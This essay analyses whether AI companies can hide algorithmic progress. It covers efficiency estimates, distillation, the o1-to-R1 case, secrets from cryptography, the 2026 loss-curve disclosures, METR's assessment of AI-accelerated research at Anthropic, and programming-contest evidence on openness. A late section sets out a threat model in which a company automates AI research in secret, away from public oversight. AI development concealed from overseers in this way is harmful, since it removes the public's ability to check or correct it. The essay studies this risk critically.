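Gundlach and colleagues used experiments and extrapolation to estimate which innovations produced the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain at the scale of 2023's training runs. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch from the LSTM to the transformer and the 2022 correction to the rule for dividing up compute. Both changes improve efficiency more in larger training runs. The other improvements they tested help by about the same factor at any scale, and their combined effect was small.

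Google and its subsidiary DeepMind published those two changes, so the largest known advances of the period weren't secret for long. Researchers compiled the list of advances from the literature, so it would miss any secret ones, but it leaves limited room for them. The older estimate for the same years was a 22,000-fold gain, 6.5 times what Gundlach and colleagues could explain. They suggest that data selection, better ways of splitting text into fragments, or many small innovations could account for the difference. Both totals are too uncertain for 6.5 to be a firm limit on secret progress, and neither covers the years since 2023, when companies became much more secretive.

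An advance that helps much only at large scale is hard for outsiders to recognise. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A new design might cut the compute needed for a training run by only 10% at $10^{20}$ operations but by a factor of 4 at $10^{25}$. An academic who heard about the design and tested it on a small model would probably dismiss it. Some methods may even make small models worse. A small outside replication that finds little benefit is therefore weak evidence of how useful the method is to a company with a hundred thousand times as much compute.

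Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Part of a leading company's knowledge is therefore which ideas, including published ones, still work at large scale. It learns this from experiments, which use most of its compute. Someone who learns an idea but not the test results has only part of the secret, and may not be able to afford the tests. A rival with similar resources can run them itself, so this knowledge should spread more easily among the leading companies than from them to everyone else.

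Growth in compute can also look like hidden algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of transformers that all use the same methods but ever more compute. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale, but it doesn't grow at all when measured against a simpler transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* applies this argument to Epoch AI's older estimate and concludes that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have probably been worth less than tenfold since 2018. The essay counts data, hardware-specific optimisation and reinforcement learning separately, so companies could still have a lot to hide.

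### How secrets end

Employees spread secrets when they change jobs, but unevenly. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI. Some researchers leave the largest companies for smaller ones, as when OpenAI staff went to the French developer Mistral, but many more have reason to move to companies that pay more. Hiring should therefore spread methods quickly among the richest companies and leave the public and smaller developers further behind.

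Published work, even by outsiders, can also reveal what a secretive company is doing. In late 2020, DeepMind announced the results of AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein shapes, but only briefly described how it worked. A small academic team came close to its performance within seven months. Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile, because people put much more effort into doing something once they know it is possible.

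Rivals can also imitate a model by asking it questions and training their own model on the answers, a process usually called distillation. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. About 4 billion word fragments are enough for distillation, and Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Distillation passes on much of a model's capability without revealing the method behind it, so a company can lose its advantage while its method stays secret, but only if it lets outsiders use the model.

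Finally, someone else may have the same idea. Researchers have measured how often people independently find the same software flaw, but rediscovery is harder to measure for AI methods because a company that rediscovers a rival's secret usually keeps it secret too.

The four-month lag between the best closed and downloadable models reflects all these processes. The lag was about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Using private tests that developers can't prepare for, *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a lag of seven or eight months would be more realistic. If methods improve sixfold a year, they improve 1.8-fold in four months and 3.3-fold in eight.

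These figures measure how long an advantage lasts, but a method can stay secret for longer than that. They also count from a model's release, so they leave out any time the developer kept the model to itself. And they are averages for only the best downloadable models. According to the forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, two public model families from 2023, were still behind DeepMind's Gopher from 2021, even though their developers had made no obvious mistake.

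### From o1 to R1

The best-documented recent case began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before answering, and showed that results improved with more training and more time to think. It didn't publish the training method, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, which made o1 harder to imitate.

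DeepSeek demonstrated its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1's release, it released R1, with downloadable weights and a paper on the method. DeepSeek had given its V3 model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. The model made a group of attempts at each problem, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The model learned to produce long chains of reasoning without human-written examples to copy, although DeepSeek added some examples to make the final model's reasoning more readable. DeepSeek had already published the central algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1's release.

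DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics. Epoch AI puts R1's training compute at about a tenth of o1's, but calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. DeepSeek may have trained partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI doubts that distillation fully explains such cases, because a model generally needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well across many kinds of task. Several other laboratories produced reasoning models within months. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes this as a recurring cycle in which one company pulls ahead with an advance, then the others work out what it did and close the gap.

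The case supports premise 1 because the advance was large. By one of Epoch AI's estimates, early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. The case counts against premise 2, at least for the period after release, because four months is too short to accumulate several advances of that size. But OpenAI must have had a working version before September 2024, and nobody outside the company knows how long before.

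Two events in the case could have produced a jump, and the first was the release of o1. On the capability scale that Epoch AI built from 38 benchmarks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024, and o1-mini, the smaller model released with the o1 preview, scored 2.16 in September. The top score rose by 0.35, when the average pace would have added about 0.13, so the release put the public frontier roughly five months ahead of schedule. The effect looks smaller over a longer period. Epoch AI found that a forecast made in September 2024 by extending the earlier trend would have only slightly underestimated the following year's models, even though all the record-setting ones were reasoning models.

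In the second event, DeepSeek published a working method. The sharp fall in share prices showed that many investors were surprised, but the best available capability barely changed because people could already use o1. Publication mainly increased the number of developers who could build a reasoning model.

### Two long-kept secrets in cryptography

Some secrets last much longer than four months. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Two colleagues found practical ways to do this, Clifford Cocks in 1973 and Malcolm Williamson in 1974. These ideas are the foundations of public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic. GCHQ did not reveal the work until December 1997.

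GCHQ's advances did accumulate, as premise 2 requires, with Cocks and Williamson both building on Ellis's idea, but academics soon made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, together with a technique essentially the same as Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found the equivalent of Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ's lead therefore lasted between two and six years, depending on the discovery. For the next two decades, it was hiding only that it had been first. By the time it told the public in 1997, web browsers were already using public-key cryptography to protect payments, and the announcement changed the historical record without giving anyone a new capability.

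The second secret was differential cryptanalysis, an attack in which someone encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and uses the differences between the results to work out the key. Researchers at IBM discovered it in 1974 while designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES). The National Security Agency (NSA) already knew about it, and IBM agreed to keep it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and published it in 1990. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, confirmed that IBM had known about it.

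This secret lasted 16 years. IBM had chosen the tables inside DES to resist the attack, and although anyone could read those tables from 1975 onwards, academics wondered for years why IBM had chosen them. So a public product does not always reveal the method behind it, and R1's quick arrival after o1 may not be typical. Much of the difference probably arises because far fewer people outside government were studying how to break ciphers in the 1970s than are now working on language models at rival companies.

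The disclosure of differential cryptanalysis did little damage to DES, which banks around the world relied on, because its designers had already known about the attack and strengthened the cipher against it. Even Biham and Shamir's best attack on the full version of DES required encrypting about 140 trillion chosen messages, which was impractical. But they broke several ciphers whose designers had not known about the attack, including the Japanese cipher FEAL-8, and the users of those ciphers did suddenly lose security in 1990.

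## How a faster pace of progress can go unseen from outside

Outsiders can rediscover a company's secret method but not its pace of improvement, which is documented in the company's own records. Until late 2026, they had to infer that pace from released models. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed some of their records, which showed that a measure of progress had sped up at both companies many months earlier.

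### What pretraining loss measures

At each step of pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every word fragment that could come next. The pretraining loss is an average over a test text that the model hasn't seen:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of fragments in the text and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. If a model gave the right fragment a probability of one in eight every time, its loss would be about 2.08 and its perplexity would be 8, the same as for a guess among eight equally likely fragments.

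Developers track loss because it lets them forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, as Kaplan notes. They can also try a new method on small models and check the loss before committing to a large run. Lorica adds that loss has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss can still distinguish between models that all score 100% on an exam, because no model predicts text perfectly.

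Mowshowitz points out that loss figures are hard to compare between companies, which use different test texts and split words into fragments differently. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov examined 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much progress goes unmeasured because loss leaves out reinforcement learning. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At a fixed pretraining loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. Anyone tracking only loss would therefore have missed roughly half of the progress.

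### The break in OpenAI's curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released loss figures for 13 models, the first it had made public. It measured the loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Two days later, Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, the loss fell more in nine months of 2026 (about 0.12) than in the four years before (about 0.09).

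If methods stay the same, steady growth in compute should make the line flatten, because each further doubling adds less. An upward bend therefore means that compute grew faster, methods improved faster, or both.

The loss curve was nearly flat before the break. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and the improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from post-training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Someone who had seen only the loss curve in 2025 would have thought that OpenAI was making no progress, while its reasoning models were transforming the field.

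The break may be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by Mowshowitz, suspects that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Newer models train on more code, so a test on code may make them look better than they are. Ivanov found that his own results hardly changed when he measured loss on web text instead. This weakens the objection, but he could not test OpenAI's models. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into fragments. The newer scheme uses fewer, longer fragments, each harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the early slope looks too flat and the break too sharp.

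### Nine months, and what outsiders could see

If the break is real, the public learned of it about nine months after it began. OpenAI could have known more than nine months before the public did, since Cotra and Denain date each model by its release and OpenAI knew a model's loss before releasing it. The gap could also be shorter, since nobody could have recognised a new trend from a single model and even OpenAI's staff probably needed a few months to be sure.

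Outsiders had other signs that AI progress was speeding up. *METR Time Horizons* reports METR's finding that the length of task models could complete was doubling about every 3.5 months, rather than every 7 as METR had first estimated. But that finding covered models from 2024 and 2025, before OpenAI's break. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* examined benchmarks, revenue, compute prices and researchers' productivity. Revenue seemed to be accelerating, though mainly because of Anthropic, and compute prices might have been rising, as one would expect if better algorithms were making each chip more valuable. But Todd doubted that AI had made researchers productive enough to speed up progress by much.

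Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In July, Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code still implied that AI more than doubled what individual researchers could do. Someone reading these reports could therefore have suspected by the summer that progress was speeding up, but could not have measured the change.

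The best-known public measure showed no break from trend for OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss data depart from their earlier trend, while two capability indexes, ECI and MCI, do not. METR tentatively attributes this gap to differences in how well models use the additional text they write while working on a problem. Loss doesn't measure that skill, so a model that predicts text much better may not improve as much on a benchmark that allows long reasoning.

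This limits how well the episode supports premise 3. Almost all of the models on OpenAI's chart were already on sale, so anyone could test them. OpenAI had hidden how fast one part of its research was moving, but it made the resulting capabilities available with each release. Publishing the curve changed forecasts but didn't give anyone a new capability.

### A backlog, more compute or help from AI

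*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the LessWrong forum, offers an explanation that needs no speed-up in research. In about March 2026, close to the bend in the curve, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model internally named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw writes that OpenAI was also widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research to a stock of chips it had not been using for larger pretraining runs. The largest training runs usually take three or four months by outside estimates, and five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time for a few overlapping increases in scale.

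This would be an overhang in the strict sense, with both methods and hardware going unused until something made them usable. But secrecy would not have caused it. The methods went unused because OpenAI could not get large pretraining runs to work. Publishing them would not have let OpenAI use them sooner, although a rival might have used them first. According to gw, public information already explained most of the bend, and METR should have included this explanation as the default against which to judge others.

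It is easier to explain the bend in November than it would have been to predict it in March. Outsiders could tell from Brockman's remark that something large was coming, but it included no number they could have used to work out a sevenfold change. If gw is right, neither slope represents OpenAI's underlying pace. Loss has fallen by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year since GPT-3.5, about twice the earlier rate and less than a third of the later one.

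More compute is already part of gw's explanation, and OpenAI's loss figures alone can't separate it from better methods. Help from AI fits the timing less well, because developers had to finish the research behind the February models by 2025, when AI agents were much weaker. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports, using OpenAI's figures, that the company's researchers who use AI most doubled their spending on it between 10 July and 15 August 2026, but that was months after the break. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of AI-assisted breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. AI may well have contributed to OpenAI's later models, but it probably did not start the acceleration.

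If a backlog explains the steeper curve, the slope should return to something like its average once the backlog runs out, whereas the curve should keep getting steeper if AI is doing more of the research. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model with an even lower loss than GPT-6.2, so any backlog had not run out by November.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evidence about Anthropic is more direct because METR studied the company from inside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of access, from 12 August to 29 October. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models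 About Twice as Fast* (2026).

On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the main measurement, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. All of these figures concern well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely they track real-world usefulness.

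METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

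Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said rival developers could use the confidential details to move faster. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Publishing the evidence would have let others try to settle the question, though they might not have succeeded.

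These redactions complicate the distinction between secrecy about methods and secrecy about pace. A company can publish a capability score without helping its rivals much, but publishing an estimate of how much efficiency it gained from a particular kind of research could help them decide where to look. Anthropic evidently chose more secrecy than OpenAI did, at least until December, when it published its own loss curve.

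### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic said publicly in its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

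The difference matters because Anthropic had set a threshold at that level. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes it as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already passed the company's early warning threshold.

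In May METR had objected to a related weakness in Anthropic's February risk report, which it said overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could fully automate the work. A company that watches only for full automation can go through a large acceleration without reporting anything unusual. METR published its estimate of the faster trend's size about a year after the trend began, although for much of that year there was too little data for anyone to be certain.

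### Reinforcement learning arriving late

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the forum writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance is the main cause. Epoch AI notes that the 2024 acceleration in the industry's best ECI scores roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. nostalgebraist attributes that acceleration to OpenAI, which dominated the frontier at the time. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast. Each company has therefore sped up once. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration to the first, the frontier might now be moving four times as fast as before 2024.

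On this reading, Anthropic started using reinforcement learning on a large scale later than OpenAI, and METR measured the result. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 to coding agents, because agents were too weak at the time. A similar change at Anthropic a year later could have the same ordinary cause. It would also have been visible from outside, since nostalgebraist finds the late-2025 break in the public ECI scores without Anthropic's internal data.

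METR's evidence on compute doesn't refute nostalgebraist's explanation, because a company can shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. METR also allows for non-AI factors in late 2025, when this explanation fits best. The explanation is weaker for the later part of 2026, because a one-time change in training should eventually stop adding speed. METR also saw evidence that nostalgebraist could not, and it attributes most of the current acceleration to AI.

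dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a mixture also fits. In that version, the Mythos model produced a single jump, after which scores rose about 1.6 times as fast as before. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. dprkay's own guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. With so few models and such wide error bars, the public chart can't decide between a steady acceleration and a jump followed by a smaller one.

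### How overestimated compute hides better methods

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve next to OpenAI's, and both show loss falling over time. He also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Public estimates of their training compute, he said, had typically been too high. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years.

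An outsider who overestimates compute will underestimate algorithms by the same factor. Epoch AI's model of capability, rearranged, gives the quality of a developer's methods as

$$b = C - k \ln F$$

where $C$ is the measured capability and $F$ is the training compute. Everyone can measure $C$, so if the estimate of $F$ is $m$ times too high, the estimate of $b$ is too low by $k \ln m$. That is the same as missing an $m$-fold gain in efficiency. Suppose that outsiders credit a model with $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations when it used $10^{26}$. Its developer's methods are then five times as efficient as they believe.

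If outsiders overestimate a company's compute by the same factor every year, they will underestimate the level of its methods but not their rate of improvement. They will underestimate the rate only if the error grows. For example, if their compute estimate is accurate one year and double the true amount the next, they will measure a sixfold improvement in methods when the real one was twelvefold. This could easily happen if a company buys many more chips and analysts assume that its largest training runs grew in proportion, when the company used the chips for experiments or to serve customers.

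Kaplan's account is another reason to doubt Mertens and colleagues' conclusion that compute explained most progress at the frontier, because that conclusion relied on outside estimates of this kind. But Kaplan has an inside view of only one company, and developing a model takes more compute than training it. Anthropic also needed chips to test the methods, and Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A low figure for the final training run may mean that the company used more compute to find out how to train efficiently.

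### Automated research in secret

The most serious version of the worry is that a company could automate AI research and keep the results secret. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo (2025) expects this to happen by default. By AGI (artificial general intelligence) he means a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He guessed that a new capability was typically announced three to nine months after it first existed. A company with AGI would want to extend that delay while the system helped build stronger successors, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government order to stop. Automated research would also need fewer people, so fewer could leak the secret.

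A long disclosure lag hides more progress when research speeds up. If research ran twice as fast, methods that had improved sixfold a year would improve 36-fold, and a six-month lag would hide a 6-fold improvement instead of a 2.4-fold one. A few dozen people would decide whether the new systems were safe, and everyone else would learn of several generations of progress at once.

Kokotajlo once thought openness about AGI would do harm by intensifying the race. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could. He also expects the Chinese government to find out whatever a company hides from Americans, and compares this with the Manhattan Project, which kept its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Hidden progress would then surprise mainly the public and most of its representatives.

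Competition and financial markets work against such a secret. A company that withholds its best models gives its rivals a chance to win its customers, and the best downloadable models are usually only months behind. The company must also keep raising money for chips and data centres, and investors want evidence of progress. Its employees talk, as more than two dozen sources did to the reporter who wrote about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's S-1 is the clearest example of a market forcing a company to reveal a secret, because a company that sells shares to the public has to tell buyers about important risks. Kokotajlo concedes that AGI might have to learn from millions of customers, which would make it hard to hide.

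Each of these pressures has limits. A company could sell weaker models to pay for stronger ones that it keeps private, or show its results only to a few investors. Satellite images of a data centre don't reveal whether its chips are serving customers or running experiments, and if the gains come mainly from algorithms, as Kaplan says they have at Anthropic, counting chips would miss most of them. The S-1 appeared about a year after Anthropic's progress sped up. That was soon enough for outsiders to learn of a twofold acceleration while it was still happening, but Kokotajlo's scenario could be over in less than a year.

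## Whether openness makes progress smoother

Testing premise 4 means comparing today's secretive AI industry with a hypothetical one in which developers publish their methods as they find them. Programming contests are a small-scale substitute, because the organisers can decide whether contestants see each other's code.

### Tweaks and leaps

Between 1998 and 2012, the software company MathWorks ran a series of week-long contests. Each set a problem too hard to solve exactly in the time available, such as finding the shortest round trip through a long list of cities. A program's score depended mainly on how good its answers were and how fast it ran. In the original format, everyone could see an entry's code and score as soon as it was graded. Contestants could copy the leading program, change one line and resubmit it under their own names.

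*In Praise of Tweaking* (Gulley, 2016, first published in 2004), by one of the organisers, calls such minor changes "tweaks" and entirely new approaches "leaps". Someone who didn't understand the leading program could take the lead by replacing a slow line with a faster one. The best score therefore improved in steps. A leap produced a large improvement and gave everyone new code to work on, and many tweaks followed until there was little left to gain.

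When contestants can't see each other's code, only the leader can make small changes to the best program. Everyone else must either refine a worse program or beat the best one in a single large jump, without seeing it. Hiding the best program should therefore lead to fewer improvements on it, and a larger share of them should be large jumps. If AI research works the same way, premise 4 follows.

### The radical-and-incremental model

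Yin and Wang (2026) model this process mathematically in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*. A solution has many components, each with a score between 0 and 1, and its performance is a weighted sum of those scores. People make attempts one after another. With probability $p$, an attempt is radical, ignoring earlier work and drawing new random scores for every component. Otherwise it is incremental, copying the best solution so far and drawing a new score for one component. Once someone improves that component, the search moves to the next.

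The waiting time between records follows from a simple fact about random draws. If someone has made $n$ draws and makes $w$ more, the highest of them all is equally likely to be any one of the $n+w$, so the chance that the new draws set no record is $n/(n+w)$. For radical attempts, the relevant count starts at the beginning. For incremental attempts it restarts at each record, because the search has just moved to a fresh component. After $n$ attempts in total and $Q$ attempts since the last record, the chance of no record in the next $w$ attempts is therefore approximately

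$$\frac{n}{n+w}\cdot\frac{Q}{Q+w}$$

The probability $p$ cancels out, so the result is the same for almost any mixture of radical and incremental attempts.

Suppose people have made 1,000 attempts. If the last record came 10 attempts ago, the chance of another within the next 10 is about 50%. If it came 200 attempts ago, the chance is about 6%. Records therefore arrive in bursts with long gaps between them. The total number of records after $n$ attempts grows roughly in proportion to $n/\ln n$, or only $\ln n$ if every attempt is radical. Going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 multiplies $n/\ln n$ by 7.5 and $\ln n$ by 1.3.

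Yin and Wang compared the model with 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine datasets. The datasets cover superconducting materials, protein structures, AI benchmarks, biomedical modelling, three series of programming and data-science contests, Formula 1 racing and laboratory experiments in which people built wheels. About 85% of the solutions come from the data-science site Kaggle, but in every dataset records came in bursts, and the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one took to arrive.

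### Contests that hid the code

In 2004 MathWorks began hiding contestants' code for the first two days of each contest and opening it for the rest. Yin and Wang compared these hidden phases with the same days of earlier, fully open contests and with the open phases that followed them. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records over the same interval.

But the organisers hid scores as well as code. Poh (2005) announced in *MATLAB Programming Contest* that contestants would see neither code nor scores on the first day, and only scores on the second. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, describe stricter rules, under which contestants did not learn even their own scores on the first day and learned only their rank on the second. People who don't know their own scores can't tell whether a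 change has helped. The 2.3 figure therefore combines the effects of method openness and capability openness, but premise 4 depends on the effect of method openness alone.

The comparison within contests is also complicated because contestants could suddenly combine two days of one another's hidden ideas when the code became visible. Some of the extra records may have come from that backlog, which would be a small version of the release described in premise 3.

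Yin and Wang also examined who sets records when solutions stay hidden. In the data-science contests, the current record holder's chance of breaking the record on each attempt stayed nearly constant over long stretches, while everyone else's chance fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of attempts already made. Similarly, in the model, the holder's chance halves between the 100th attempt and the 10,000th, while everyone else's falls about a hundredfold.

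Ability may explain part of this gap, because better programmers are more likely to hold the record. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, found that only 22% of participants in the MathWorks contests ever took the lead, even when all the code was open. These leaders submitted ten times as many entries as the others on average, and most mixed copying with ideas of their own. Their entries also tended to score better than other people's even when they did not take the lead.

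If the advantage of access carries over to AI, a leading company can keep refining its best model in private, while its rivals need leaps to overtake it. The leader's best model could then improve in small steps even though the methods are secret. Secrecy about methods would make the rivals' progress more uneven, but it would not necessarily have that effect on the progress the public sees.

### More steps or smaller steps

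Premise 4 is about the size of the steps, which a count of records doesn't measure. If open and closed contests ended with the same total improvement, 2.3 times as many records in the open contests would make their average step less than half as large. But if the open contests improved more in total, their steps could have been just as large. Even if the average step was smaller, the largest jumps could have been the same size.

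In their 2018 study, Miu and colleagues measured the size of the steps. They analysed 47,967 entries to 19 MathWorks contests, using only the open part of contests that had hidden phases. Among the entries that took the lead, there were 16 tweaks for every leap, but the average leap improved the score about 11 times as much as the average tweak. Together, these figures imply that tweaks produced about 60% of the total improvement and leaps about 40%, though this split is rough because the leaps varied greatly in size. Even with full openness, then, the contests had jumps as well as long periods with little progress.

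Published AI research has been uneven too. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best results on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet improved continuously, while those on another benchmark, PROTEINS, stagnated and then rose in a burst. Researchers sometimes lose interest in a benchmark, so a stall doesn't always mean that methods have stopped improving.

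Openness might even make some leaps larger. In the MathWorks contests, code became less varied over time as people copied the leading program, and half of all entries were more than 90% similar to it. Miu and colleagues warn that people may neglect a promising new approach if it doesn't take the lead immediately. A neglected approach could then produce a bigger jump when someone finally makes it work.

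### An experiment that hid only the code

The cleanest test of openness about methods is Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*. They randomly divided 733 people into three groups and gave them two weeks to write a program that annotates genetic sequences. All participants could see the scores and rankings within their group. Members of one group could also see each other's code throughout, members of another could see it only in the second week, and members of the third never could.

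| | Code hidden | Code hidden for the first week | Code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |

When the code was visible, most contestants' scores rose smoothly and stayed close to the best score. When it was hidden, contestants' scores moved up and down independently, and most remained far behind the leader. This is the best experimental support for premise 4, because both groups knew how good the leading program was but only one knew how it worked. But the smooth curves describe individual contestants, and Boudreau and Lakhani did not measure the size of the jumps in the best score.

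Boudreau and Lakhani also ran each condition only once, so chance could have affected the results. The third group's results fell between those of the other two on every measure in the table, although its median score was the highest of the three. That group resembled an industry that suddenly publishes its secrets. But they compared the groups' overall results rather than changes over time, so the experiment can't show whether scores jumped when the code became visible.

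### Smoother may also mean sooner

Premise 4 assumes that openness changes the size of the steps but not the total amount of progress. In Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment, openness seems to have changed the amount as well. The group that shared code reached a much higher score in the same two weeks, with fewer than a third as many submissions. If openness halved the average step but made steps 2.3 times as frequent, progress would be 15% faster, and society would see more warning signs but have less time to act on them.

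Openness can also discourage effort. In the same experiment, sharing code reduced the participation rate from 19% to 14%, and participants reported working about 10 hours instead of 14. They had less to gain from an idea that others could copy immediately. The MathWorks contests avoided much of this problem because people competed mainly for reputation, and a typical prize was a T-shirt. An AI company that spends billions of dollars on research has far more to lose by sharing it, so compulsory openness might slow progress by discouraging investment.

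The contests are also a poor guide to the speed of AI research. A contestant could copy the leading program in seconds and test a change for free, whereas testing a new AI method at full scale requires an expensive training run. Because few organisations can afford one, far fewer people could refine a published method. The contests also lasted days and had a single score, while AI developers pursue many goals over years.

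### When publication causes the jump

Openness can cause sudden jumps in capability, although Bostrom expected closed development to make access to breakthroughs more uneven. Organisations that have chips but lack a better method have a compute overhang, and publishing that method can let all of them advance at once.

The size of such a jump depends on who has the idea. Suppose that a new method is worth $a$ times as much compute, that its discoverer has compute $F_d$, and that the largest developer has compute $F_{\max}$. Measured by how much compute the old methods would need to match it, the best system anyone can build is

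$$\text{secret: } \max(aF_d,\ F_{\max}) \qquad\qquad \text{published: } aF_{\max}$$

If $a$ is 10 and the discoverer has a tenth of the largest developer's compute, the frontier stays where it was while the method is secret, but rises tenfold once the method is published and the largest developer has trained a new model with it. If the discoverer is the largest developer, publication helps others catch up without raising the frontier. The risk of a jump is therefore greatest when a small group publishes a large advance, but the secrets behind premise 1 belong mostly to companies with a lot of compute.

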